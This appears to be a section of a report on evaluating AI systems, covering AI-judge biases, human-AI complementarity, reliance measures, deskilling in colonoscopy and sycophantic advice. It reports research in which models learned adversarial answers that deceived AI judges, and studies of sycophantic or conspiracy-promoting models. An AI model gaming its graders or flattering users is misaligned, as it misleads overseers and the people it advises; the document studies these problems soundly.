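When none of these checks is available, developers often use an AI judge. This replaces a person's impression with that of a model, which has its own biases. AI judges preferred longer texts both in Huyen's example of incorrect answers and in the debate training at Google DeepMind.

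The order of the answers can also matter. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed AI judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 24%. GPT-4 also favoured its own answers by about 10 percentage points more than human judges did, and Claude-v1 by about 25, but there was too little data to be sure this was self-preference. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Guiming Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that invented references could also sway AI judges.

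These models are long out of date, so the figures don't describe current judges. Evaluators can still guard against the same biases. They can show each pair in both orders and discard verdicts that change, use a judge from a different developer, and check that the sources in an answer exist.

Newer measurements suggest that an AI judge also has to be good at the task itself. Ballon's group had five leading models answer the 4,181 Omni-MATH problems that remained after cleaning, then compared the verdicts of two AI judges, GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, a model made for this benchmark. Both judges could see the answer key, so they only had to decide whether an answer matched it.

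That can be harder than it sounds. For one problem, the key gives a sum of *n* terms:

min(*n*, 1) + min(*n* − 1, 3) + min(*n* − 2, 5) + … + min(1, 2*n* − 1)

GPT-5 gave *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. This equals the sum for every *n*. For *n* = 3, for example, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and 3 × 4/3 is also 4. Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because the two expressions had different structures, while GPT-5 mini recognised that they were equivalent.

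The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found faulty problems or answer keys in 14. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. That rate applies only to disagreements. The two judges agreed on most answers, and the sample excludes any mistakes they both made.

The choice of judge affected some models more than others. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and another about 4 points higher. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini was the judge. Omni-Judge's verdicts came from an answer key, but a developer who relied on them could still have picked the wrong model.

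Both judges had trouble with problems that didn't suit a simple comparison with the answer key. One problem asked for the perimeter of a figure it didn't include. GPT-5 correctly asked for the figure, but Omni-Judge marked the response wrong. In another case, GPT-5 gave a correct proof but lost the point because the key contained only a short final answer.

Judging a speech is harder still, because there is no answer key. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) compared AI judges with people on more than 600 debate speeches. Larger models came close to individual human ratings in some respects, but their overall pattern of judgement differed substantially from people's. Closer agreement would have made the models better substitutes for human raters, but it wouldn't have shown that the speeches they rated highly had better arguments, since style may have swayed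 the human raters too.

Training a model to please an AI judge makes these weaknesses more important. Yixin Liu, Arman Cohan, Yuandong Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges are harder to fool when they reason before giving a verdict. They trained language models against small judges that had learned from the verdicts of a larger one. The models quickly learned to exploit the judges that didn't reason. Models trained against reasoning judges did much better, and the larger judge also rated their answers highly. But these models did so by learning to write adversarial answers that deceived AI judges, including judges on a popular benchmark that had played no part in the training.

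A second AI judge is not an independent check if it shares the first one's weaknesses. If both give high scores, a developer might conclude that the model has improved when it has only learned a trick that works on both. Tests with known answers, or careful human review, could reveal the trick.

### Where people still have to judge

Experts remain necessary for proofs that nobody has formalised. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems that each required a complete proof. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, mathematicians graded AI proofs during a two-day meeting at Harvard and accepted those whose flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores depended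 partly on how strict the graders were.

Research in other fields is often harder to evaluate, because researchers also have to choose what to measure and decide whether the results answer the original question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result.

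Automated tests could have confirmed that the agents' code ran, but not that the research was good. The original authors were well placed to judge that because they had worked on the same questions, though this may also have made them favour their own approach. Two case studies are too few to show how often AI research would fail such a review. In a larger study, other experts could compare the agents' work with the authors' without knowing which was which.

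## Do people and AI decide better together than apart?

Where no automatic check exists, a person often decides with help from an AI system, as when a radiologist reads a scan and then looks at a program's suggestion. The weaker of two standards for judging whether this works, human augmentation, requires the person with the AI to do better than the person alone. The stronger, complementarity, requires the pair to do better than either would alone. Suppose a radiologist is right on 70% of scans, the program on 80%, and the radiologist using the program on 75%. This meets the first standard but not the second, because the program alone would have diagnosed more patients correctly.

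*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity, in which a person and an AI together outperform either one alone, as a yes-or-no property of the pair on a particular task, measured against ground truth. If the AI scores 80% alone and the person scores lower, a pair that scores 81% passes just as a pair that scores 90% does. Evaluators should therefore report the scores of the person, the AI and the pair.

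### What the experiments found on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that came out between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Compared with people alone, people with AI did clearly better (*g* = 0.64). Compared with whichever of the two was better alone, they did worse:

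| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creation tasks the person can supply the idea while the AI does the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. Accepting or rejecting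 an answer is a decision task, so a judge in an evaluation is doing the kind of task that showed losses.

The result also depended a great deal on whether people or the AI did better alone. One team used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in pictures, people scored 81% alone, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro's group thinks that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. That would explain the pattern, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

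Most of these experiments used older classification systems rather than chatbots. Recchia and colleagues point out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction, which suggested the loss might disappear with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI and found much the same pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20, which was still statistically significant.

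AI agents did most of the work for this update, from finding the papers to copying out the numbers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread them. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular use. Still, two sets of studies with almost no overlap, one mostly about older AI and one about generative AI, both found that people usually do better with AI than alone, but that the pair usually does worse than whichever of them is better alone.

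### Why everything depends on the disagreements

An invented example with 100 yes-or-no questions shows where a gain has to come from. A person answers them alone, and so does an AI. We then replace the AI with a stronger one:

| | First AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 67 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 3 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 28 |
| Neither right | 10 | 2 |
| Person's score alone | 70 | 70 |
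| AI's score alone | 80 | 95 |

Suppose the person keeps the shared answer whenever the two agree. With the first AI, that gives 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the person has to settle the other 30 questions. If they choose correctly in 60% of these disagreements, they get 18 more right and the pair scores 78, eight points better than the person alone and two points worse than the AI. To achieve complementarity, the person has to settle more than 20 of the 30 correctly, or more than two-thirds.

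With the stronger AI, there are 31 disagreements and the AI is right in 28 of them, so the person must choose correctly in over 90% of them for the pair to beat the AI alone. If the person still chooses correctly in 60%, the pair scores about 86, nine points below the AI. As with the judges and advisers in an earlier section, a more accurate AI leaves the person fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to overturn. Even settling every disagreement correctly would add only three points to the AI's score, compared with ten before.

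A person who always sides with the AI scores 60 + 20 = 80 with the first AI and 67 + 28 = 95 with the stronger one, the same as the AI's own score both times. Deferring every time therefore adds no oversight, even though it raises the person's score from 70 to 95.

### Measuring reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Someone who follows wrong advice over-relies on the AI, and someone who rejects right advice under-relies on it. To measure this, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, because someone who already agreed with the AI may not have relied on it at all. This gives two rates:

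relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

The under-reliance rate is then 1 − RAIR, and the over-reliance rate is 1 − RSR. The over-reliance rate counts only wrong answers that the AI talked the judge into, so it is narrower than the false acceptance rate from the first section, which also includes wrong answers the judge would have given anyway.

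If *CA* is the number of cases in which only the advice was right, and *IA* the number in which only the person was right, the pair beats the AI when

RSR × *IA* > (1 − RAIR) × *CA*

The left side shows the AI's mistakes that the person corrects, and the right side shows the AI's right answers that the person rejects. Suppose a person has a RAIR of 90% and an RSR of 30%. With the first AI in the example, they correct 3 mistakes and reject 2 right answers, so the pair scores 81 and achieves complementarity. With the stronger AI, they correct about 1 mistake and reject about 3 right answers, so the pair scores about 93, two points below the AI alone.

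Schemmer and colleagues call a person's reliance on an AI appropriate only if the pair achieves complementarity. This standard is strict because a person sometimes can't tell from the case that the AI is wrong. They acknowledge that if all of the AI's mistakes were like that, and the AI were better than the person on average, following it every time would be the most accurate choice.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition mixes up two problems. A person can follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or can follow it about the right number of times but on the wrong questions. They define the reliance level as

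*γ* = Pr(final answer is the AI's | the AI and the person disagree)

They compare it with the *γ* of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. A person over-relies if their *γ* is higher than the ideal one, and under-relies if it is lower. The scores then show how much each problem costs:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*<sub>m</sub>) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*R*<sub>m</sub> − *B*) / Δ

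*B* is the pair's actual score and *R* is the ideal decision-maker's score. *R*<sub>m</sub> is what the ideal decision-maker would score if they had to follow the AI as often as the real person does. Δ is *R* minus the score of the better party alone, which is the most that working together could add.

Suppose the person who scored 78 with the first AI followed it in 13 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right and in 5 of the 10 where only they were right. They followed the AI in 18 of 30 disagreements, so *γ* is 60%. If the information in each case is enough to settle it, the ideal decision-maker follows the AI in only those 20 cases (67%) and scores 90. If the ideal decision-maker could follow the AI only 18 times, it would score 88. The reliance loss is (90 − 88) / 10 = 0.2, and the discrimination loss is (88 − 78) / 10 = 1. Telling this person to trust the AI more would recover at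 most 2 of the 12 missing points. The other 10 are missing because the person can't tell which answer is right.

In a real experiment, researchers have to estimate the ideal score from data, and they can easily set it too high by mistaking chance outcomes for predictable ones. They also haven't agreed on a definition of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three. If a person and an AI both start with a wrong answer and the person ends up with the right one, this is appropriate reliance under the first definition, unclassified under the second, and "beneficial under-reliance" under the third. A figure for appropriate reliance therefore means little unless the researchers state which definition they used.

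### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

Many researchers have hoped that an AI's explanations would help people notice when it is wrong, because a bad answer should come with a bad explanation. But explanations might also just make people agree with the AI more often, which is enough to raise their scores when the AI performs better than they do. This may partly explain why the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found that experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone.

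Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in all eight earlier studies where explanations had seemed to help, the AI would have done better without the person. For their own experiments, with 1,626 participants, they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The tasks were judging whether beer and book reviews were positive and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test.

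Participants who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, they scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve results on any task. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. When the AI was wrong on the beer reviews and LSAT questions, people did worse if they saw an explanation of its answer.

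Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the LSAT results and found that participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this hurt their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. An explanation that only made people more cautious would therefore have helped little.

Schemmer's group found a more favourable result when 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words behind the AI's advice raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, which was only just significant, and RSR hardly changed, going from 72% to 69%. People accepted more right advice without clearly accepting more wrong advice. But even with the highlighting they scored only 56%, not clearly better than the 54% they scored without any advice. The researchers had selected the advice so that half of it was wrong, which made the AI no more accurate than guessing.

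These experiments used highlighted words or short expert-written arguments, whereas a current chatbot can write a fluent argument for any answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested such arguments on LSAT questions, with 80 people in four equal groups. Each person answered ten questions, and ChatGPT-5's answer was right on six of them:

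| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed it when right | Corrected it when wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations helped people both to accept its right answers and to correct its wrong ones, so they did more than increase agreement. The group given these explanations was the only one to beat the AI's 60% accuracy. However, each group had only 20 people, and no group worked without AI, so the study can't establish that people and AI decide better together than apart. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

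The explanations didn't help with visual puzzles, where people find the missing picture in a pattern. In one study, the accuracy of 27 people rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, but they became more confident. In a larger study, people who saw explanations written by a language model corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. People can probably check a written argument about a logic question against the text line by line, which is much harder with a verbal description of shapes.

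Another experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that explanations increased appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But people overruled wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

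Giving people sources they can check may work better than giving them an argument. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a study in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Sources aren't always enough, though, since Recchia's participants could search the whole web and still became more confident in wrong answers.

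### Should the stronger party decide alone?

If adding a person makes an AI's decisions worse, it seems sensible to leave the person out. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that on decisions with a measurable right answer, where the AI is stronger, human involvement has repeatedly made the results worse unless someone designed the collaboration with care. In the example with the stronger AI, a person who settles 60% of disagreements correctly leaves the pair with nine fewer right answers per hundred than the AI would get alone. If the questions are diagnoses, nine more patients in every hundred are misdiagnosed, and anyone who insists on a human decision should be able to say how those patients benefit from it.

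An average score counts all mistakes equally, although some do far more harm than others. Suppose the questions are whether patients have cancer, and the three cases that only the person gets right are cancers that the AI misses. The person correctly overrules the AI in two of the three, but also wrongly overrules it in 5 of the 28 cases where only the AI is right, ordering a needless scan in each of those five. The pair scores 92, three points less than the AI alone, but misses two fewer cancers. If missing a cancer is more than two and a half times as bad as a needless scan, the pair is the better choice. Guo's framework can account for this because it compares payoffs instead of counting mistakes.

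This reply works only if the person catches the costly mistakes. In Cohen's studies, the groups corrected 16% to 48% of the AI's wrong answers. A person can also add costly mistakes, such as by dismissing a cancer that the AI had found. So the possibility of a rare disaster doesn't by itself justify giving a person the final say. Researchers have to measure how often the person prevents one, and that takes a lot of data. If only 3 cases in 100 are of this kind, they need 10,000 cases to observe 300.

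The argument for leaving the person out has a similar weakness, because it assumes we know whether the person or the AI is stronger. Hospitals can find out by comparing diagnoses with later biopsies, but nobody can make that comparison for questions with no known answer.

People and AI can also divide the cases between them. For the visual puzzles, Cohen's group calculated how accurate decisions would have been using the AI's answer when it gave its top option a much higher probability than the next one, and the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the same participants when they made every decision and 60% for the AI. The researchers worked out this rule after collecting the data and didn't test it on new people, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

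Such a rule depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. For the beer and book reviews, Bansal's group split the 50 examples in each set into halves by the AI's confidence. Seven of its eight mistakes were in the less confident half. A person who checked only that half would do half the work and see almost all of the mistakes, but would miss the eighth. The rule would also miss rare, serious mistakes if the AI made them confidently.

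A person could also check a random sample of the confident answers, which would show how common such mistakes are and help the person keep the skill of recognising them. This is particularly important in an evaluation, because if judges check only the low-confidence answers, the system they are testing determines which answers they examine.

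## What besides a correct decision should count as success?

Complementarity and appropriate reliance both measure the quality of people's decisions while they use an AI system. A person could do well on both and still end up worse at the task, easier to mislead on the next question, or committed to a choice that doesn't reflect what they care about. A fuller definition of success should include such effects. But some ways AI changes people are harmless, so evaluators need to justify counting each effect as well as find a way to measure it.

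### Beliefs that follow the evidence

The persuasion trials measured how far people changed their minds, but changing someone's mind is not in itself a success or a failure. Earlier research had found that talking to an AI system could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such conversations could also strengthen it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI system that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

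The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation:

| Version of GPT-4o | Fall in belief when it argued against | Rise in belief when it argued for | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 |
| Standard | 12.9 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

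The last column is a simple measure of whether beliefs follow the evidence. Since nearly all the theories were false, it shows how much further people moved towards the truth than away from it. In the first two experiments the difference was close to zero, so people mostly followed whichever side the AI took.

Telling the AI to be accurate helped, partly because it then failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. But accurate claims can also mislead, because an AI can pick out suspicious facts and leave out the context that explains them. Belief in the conspiracy theory still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of the standard model's conversations where its claims were most accurate. An evaluator who checks each claim separately would miss such omissions, so it is important to measure what people end up believing.

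Measuring what people would do with a belief also helps. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after talking to one of four newer models. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it. That share rose by at most nine points with any model after the AI argued in favour, which could be chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share in public.

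One objection is that hardly anyone can follow the evidence on most subjects, but people who trust reliable sources will still move further towards true claims than false ones, so they would do well on this measure. Most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun, for example, because they trust those who have checked. The need for ground truth is a more serious limitation, because it rules out using the measure for most moral questions.

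### Skill without the system

People can get good results with an AI system while learning less or losing skills they already have. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high school students GPT-4 for maths practice, either as an ordinary chatbot or as a tutoring version with safeguards. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. The tutoring version largely avoided this loss. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, the researchers think students with the ordinary chatbot relied on it for solutions and didn't learn the underlying maths well enough.

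Those students were still learning. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors with an average of about 28 years' experience. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared the three months before the AI arrived with the three months after:

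| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% was statistically significant. The third row shows a problem for any test of complementarity. A person and an AI can appear to work well together because the person alone has become worse. Someone who saw only the later figures would conclude that the AI raised detection by about three points, but it didn't raise detection at all compared with the doctors' earlier performance.

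This was an observational study, so the AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary, adds that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could also affect how much they found.

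*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill through AI. A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. In both groups, chance could explain the difference between the rates before and after.

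The two studies may both be right. Budzyń's group tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen's group tested doctors after the AI was no longer available. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, but their results don't rule out a lasting one. A rough calculation from the confidence interval for experienced doctors allows for anything from a fall of five percentage points to a rise of two.

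Neither study included doctors who never used AI, so neither could separate its effect from other changes over time. A better measure would be

skill loss = change in non-users' unaided score − change in users' unaided score

If users fall from 80% to 74% while non-users rise from 80% to 81%, the loss is 1 − (−6), or seven points.

One objection to counting unaided skill as success is that the AI will always be there. Most people stopped doing long division by hand without regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that people who have GPS don't have less power over their lives because they can no longer navigate by the stars.

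Whether preserving a person's skill should count as success depends on whether that person is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. A driver who couldn't plan a route can still notice that the satnav is directing them into the sea, because checking a route takes much less skill than planning one. In a colonoscopy, checking the AI takes almost the same skill as doing the task without it, because a doctor can notice that the AI has missed an adenoma only by seeing the adenoma. In such cases, a person who loses the skill can no longer usefully check the system.

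### Control over one's own choices

Someone may have accurate beliefs and good skills but still let an AI system make choices that don't reflect their values. Sharma and colleagues describe three ways a conversation can disempower a person. If someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs above the environment when those aren't their real priorities, or write a public comment that misrepresents their position.

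The researchers had Claude models rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the ratings mostly concern the potential for disempowerment. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the person's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

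Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, people appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent an AI-written message to a partner or relative and immediately regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so "mild" and "moderate" could easily get mixed up. Two of the four researchers also worked at Anthropic.

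Developers can test for some of these problems before releasing a model. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) uses language models to write users' questions and rate an assistant's answers for six behaviours that support people's control over their lives. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation. Developers should report each behaviour separately, because a model with a good average can still have a serious weakness. Tests with simulated users can't show whether a real person would later regret a choice.

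People may reasonably object that handing over a decision is itself a choice. A busy person who lets an AI plan their holiday hasn't lost control of their life. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone isn't necessarily disempowering, and compare it with trusting a doctor. So how much people delegate is a poor measure of how much control they've lost. Researchers could instead have people write down what matters to them before a conversation, then ask them some weeks later whether the result fits. They could also check whether people understood what they were handing over and could take it back.

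### Noticing and undoing mistakes

People will make some mistakes with any AI system, so it matters whether they find out in time to do something about them. Costello's experiments give some reason for hope. After an AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to almost six points below its level before the AI argued for it.

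But these participants didn't have to discover the mistake themselves. In the conversations that Sharma's group analysed, most people who had taken on distorted beliefs with Claude's encouragement showed no regret and continued to hold them. People who regretted sending a message had often been alerted by an angry reply. Someone with a false belief about a distant event may never get such a signal.

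It is therefore useful to measure noticing and undoing separately:

share of mistakes repaired = share noticed × share of those that people manage to undo

If people notice 30% of their mistakes and undo 90% of those, they repair 27% of the total. Making every noticed mistake reversible would add only three percentage points, while noticing every mistake would raise the share repaired to 90%. To measure noticing, researchers could include a few errors in an AI's answers and later show participants evidence that contradicts those errors, without pointing out the conflict. The researchers would count how many participants went back and changed their decision, and explain the errors at the end.

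Not every decision needs this much protection. A bad film recommendation doesn't need to be reversible, and many effects of persuasion fade within months anyway. But an operation can't be undone, so someone has to notice a mistake beforehand. That can be someone other than the person using the AI, as when a pharmacist catches a doctor's error, so an evaluation should test the whole system of people and checks as well as the individual.

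### Do people prefer advice that serves them worse?

If people could tell which AI advice was good for them, developers could ask them whether they were satisfied. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how well this works for advice about personal conflicts. The 11 AI models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, the models told that person they weren't at fault in 51% of cases on average.

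In one of the paper's two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic model ended up about one point more convinced that they were in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The other experiment, in which 804 people read invented conflicts, had similar results.

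Other research supports the same conclusion. Claude users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. In Costello's first experiment, people rated the AI's arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it supported a conspiracy theory and 3.84 when it opposed one.

Even so, Cheng and colleagues haven't quite shown that people prefer advice that serves them worse. Each participant received only one kind of advice, so nobody chose between kinds. The researchers also didn't follow people's relationships afterwards or establish who had been at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live conversations. Repairing a relationship is usually good, but someone with an abusive partner may be better off hearing that they have nothing to apologise for. The experiments do show that satisfaction can rise when advice makes people more self-righteous, so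 satisfaction can't replace the other measures.

Satisfaction still deserves some weight. If two systems serve people equally well, the more pleasant one is better. People also stop using tools they dislike, or use them badly. Some of the Norwegian doctors found the AI's sound alerts disturbing, and Pedersen's group thinks that dislike of the software may partly explain why it didn't help experienced doctors.

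### A definition of success

A definition of success should set minimum requirements that a system can't offset by doing well elsewhere, and then compare the remaining benefits. Adding all these measures into one score would be a mistake, because high ratings could then make up for bad advice from the sycophantic model in Cheng's experiment.

A person and an AI system work together successfully if:

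- their decisions are at least as good as those of the best realistic alternative, taking into account how much harm each kind of mistake does;
- the AI moves people further towards true claims than false ones, and doesn't manipulate them;
- people understand what they are handing over to the AI and can take it back;
- someone can catch serious mistakes before it is too late to correct them.

People can choose among arrangements that meet all four requirements by weighing further gains in accuracy against time, cost, learning and satisfaction. Unaided skill is a requirement when the person is the only check on the system, and otherwise it is one benefit among others. For example, someone who enjoys mental arithmetic may want to keep practising it, but a calculator hasn't failed if its user stops practising.

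The best realistic alternative may be the AI working alone, although a human-AI pair that makes slightly more mistakes can still pass if those mistakes do less harm. The evaluator also has to repeat the comparison over time. As the Polish study showed, people's unaided performance may change after they start using an AI, so the evaluator should record it beforehand.

Evidence can show whether people lose skills, how often they regret a delegated choice and how many mistakes they catch. It can't settle how much skill loss is acceptable for a given gain in accuracy, or whether control over one's choices is valuable in itself. Someone who cares only about results might move the third requirement to the list of benefits and accept an AI that quietly makes better choices than people would. Others would reject that system however good its choices were. The definition above reflects the second view,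 which is a value judgement.

### A doctor whose unaided skill falls

Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28 of every 100 patients. With an AI system, the figure rises to 36. After a year, the doctor finds them in only 22 of every 100 when working without it. These figures are invented, but a gain of eight is plausible. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. (Zhou's own hospital found no clear benefit.)

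Judged only by detection, the system is a success even if it sometimes breaks down. If it works for a share *u* of patients, the average number of patients per 100 in whom the doctor finds an adenoma is

36*u* + 22(1 − *u*)

This is higher than 28 as long as the system works more than about 43% of the time. If it works 95% of the time, the average is 35.3, so occasional breakdowns are a weak reason to worry about the doctor's skill.

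A better reason is that the system makes mistakes even while it is working. Suppose the AI marks adenomas in 30 of the 36 patients, and the doctor spots the other six without its help. As the doctor's skill declines, he or she might spot only two of those six. The true figure is now 32, but the clinic still quotes the 36 it measured in the first few months. Patients are better off than before the AI arrived, but by half as much as the clinic believes.

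It would be worse if a software update made the system miss flat adenomas. A doctor who could no longer spot them wouldn't notice the misses. The clinic's records would show only that doctors were finding fewer adenomas, which might mean that the patients were healthier.

Whether the clinic meets the fourth requirement therefore depends on who else is checking. If a second specialist regularly reviews a sample of recordings without the AI's marks, the clinic could discover the problem even though the doctor has lost some skill. The doctor's skill is then one of the benefits to weigh. If the doctor is the only check, the clinic fails the requirement, even though its patients currently have better results.

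The clinic could keep the AI and ask the doctor to work without it for one patient in ten. If that brought the doctor's unaided rate back to 28, the average would fall from 36 to 35.2. Fewer than one patient in 100 would lose out, but they would be taking a risk to benefit future patients, and whether that is fair is a question of values. The doctor could also practise on recorded colonoscopies with known adenomas, which puts no patient at risk, but the clinic would have to test whether this works as well as real examinations.

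Patients care about avoiding cancer, and even the detection rate is only a proxy for that. Zhou notes that a 2025 American guideline made no recommendation for or against these systems because the evidence of their effect on cancer cases and deaths was very uncertain. The first requirement is therefore harder to verify than a rise from 28 to 36 suggests.

### Proposals from 2026

In the proposal *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that companies' usage data show how people use the expertise they already have, but not whether they are developing more. For example, a record of a student's conversation with a chatbot shows that they finished an essay but doesn't show whether they could write the next one alone.

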